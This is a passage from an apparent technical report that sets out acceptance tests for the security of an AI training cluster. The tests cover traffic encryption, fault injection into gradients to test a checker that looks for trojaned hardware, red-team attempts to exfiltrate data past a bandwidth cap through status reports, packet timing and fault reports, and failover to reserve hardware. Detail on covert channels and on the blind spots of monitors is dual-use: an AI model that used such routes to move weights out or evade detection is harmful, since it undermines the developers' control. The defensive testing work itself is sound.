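To test encryption, the cluster's operators fill some of the weights with a random 64-byte marker. They put the same marker in one replica's gradients and zeros in the others', so that the marker stays intact when the gradients are added. Then they copy the traffic at the switches and search it for the marker, which would be readable if the traffic were unencrypted. Because a suspect switch could leave traffic out of its own copy, the operators should also put optical splitters on a sample of cables.

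The recording has to include start-up, backups and recovery from a failure. In Meta's system, a recovering replica fetches the weights from another replica's CPU memory over HTTP, bypassing the GPUs' high-speed network. A test that recorded only that network would miss the transfer of a complete copy of the model.

The cluster passes if the search finds the marker on every path with encryption off and nowhere with encryption on, and if the receivers reject every packet that the testers alter. An owner who distrusts the network cards should repeat the search on the connection between each sampled card and its server. Ordinary equipment can't copy the traffic on links inside a rack, so the owner has to ask the vendor for equivalent evidence.

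### Injecting errors into one replica

This test can use a method from published experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, who attached small routines to a GPU's matrix-multiply instructions. The routines flip chosen bits just before an instruction runs and restore them afterwards, and the training script controls when this happens.

The testers can do the same in one replica, with a range of error patterns. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) provides realistic patterns from three million simulator-hours on a gate-level model of a data-centre GPU. Some of these errors flip several bits at once or affect groups of neighbouring threads. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent faults, which are closer to a trojan that acts every time. The testers should also include small, consistent changes that no accident would produce.

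Fault-injection tests should use real training data, because many faults appear only with particular inputs. ByteDance's SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues built, replays the exact work and data that led to a failure, and it has handled 40 incidents in production. If the cluster repeats suspicious steps on the same chips, the test has to keep injecting faults during the repeat, because a trojan might well act again. The experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues did not do this.

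A normal loss curve is not enough to pass a test, because rare faults may not visibly change it. In one experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues, faults in one step out of ten raised the loss from 4.30 to 4.77. Faults in one step out of a hundred raised it only to 4.33, and faults in one out of a thousand had no visible effect.

To meet the first of the two pass conditions, the checker must flag all 300 corrupted gradients that the testers make it examine, each with an error ten times the checker's tolerance. If it does, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of such errors. They should repeat the test with smaller errors to find out how much an attacker could still change.

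Second, the checker must raise few false alarms. At its most sensitive setting, the activation monitor of Xia and colleagues caught every test fault on Llama but also raised an alarm on 16.5 percent of clean steps. At the setting they chose, it raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps across both models. In the example cluster, with five-second steps, that would be about 11 false alarms a day. The spot checks would examine about 8,300 gradients a day, so three clean days without an alarm would again give 95 percent confidence that the checker raises no more than about one false alarm a day.

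The testers should also check that the sampling works. If they secretly corrupt 3,000 steps of one replica, the checker should catch about 30. A count below 19 or above 41 would suggest that the sampling isn't random or that the recorder is missing data.

### Trying to beat the outbound cap

A NIST control, *Prevent Exfiltration*, requires organizations to run exfiltration tests and lets them decide how often. Testers should measure how much data gets out, whether or not anyone notices, because the hardware cap has to hold even if monitoring fails.

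One team controls an accelerator and its server. Another team waits outside with a receiver, and the teams agree on a code beforehand. For 24 hours, the inside team tries to send out a large file of random data, which it can't compress. It should try sending the data through status reports, packet timing, the management network and fault reports.

At 1.3 kbit/s, the cap allows

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 86{,}400}{8} \approx 14 \text{ million bytes}$$

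in a day. The cluster passes if the outside team recovers no more than 14 megabytes through all routes together, and if an administrator inside the cluster can't raise the cap. If the outside team recovers nothing at all, the teams may not have tried hard enough, because the permitted reports can carry some hidden data.

Keys need a separate pass condition because the cap can't stop them from leaking. The testers collect every key the accelerators can reach and try each one on the backups and drives that have left the cluster. The cluster passes if none of the keys can decrypt any of those backups or drives.

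### Restarting on the reserve

When Salpekar and colleagues shut down one replica in a test, training halted for about three minutes, longer than they expected. A feature that smooths sudden changes in power use caused 45 seconds of the delay, and a software bug caused another 45. Restarting on another vendor's hardware will probably reveal more such problems.

Engineers can look for some problems before the accelerators arrive. Meta simulated a cluster of 100,000 GPUs on CPUs and found that the replicas would need nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. Its engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later matched that figure.

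For the acceptance test, the operators cut power to all of the main vendor's accelerators and network cards without warning the recovery team. The team loads the latest hourly checkpoint on the five reserve replicas. Each replica processes 9.6 times as much text per step as before, so a step takes about 48 seconds instead of five, and 300 steps take four hours.

A reasonable pass condition is that training resumes within a day and repeats no more than an hour of the original cluster's work. Over the 300 steps, the average loss should stay within 1 percent of the original run's loss on the same data. The 1 percent limit is a judgement based on the differences Tang and colleagues found between makes of chip. The team must also resume training without any key, login service or clock that depends on the lost machines.
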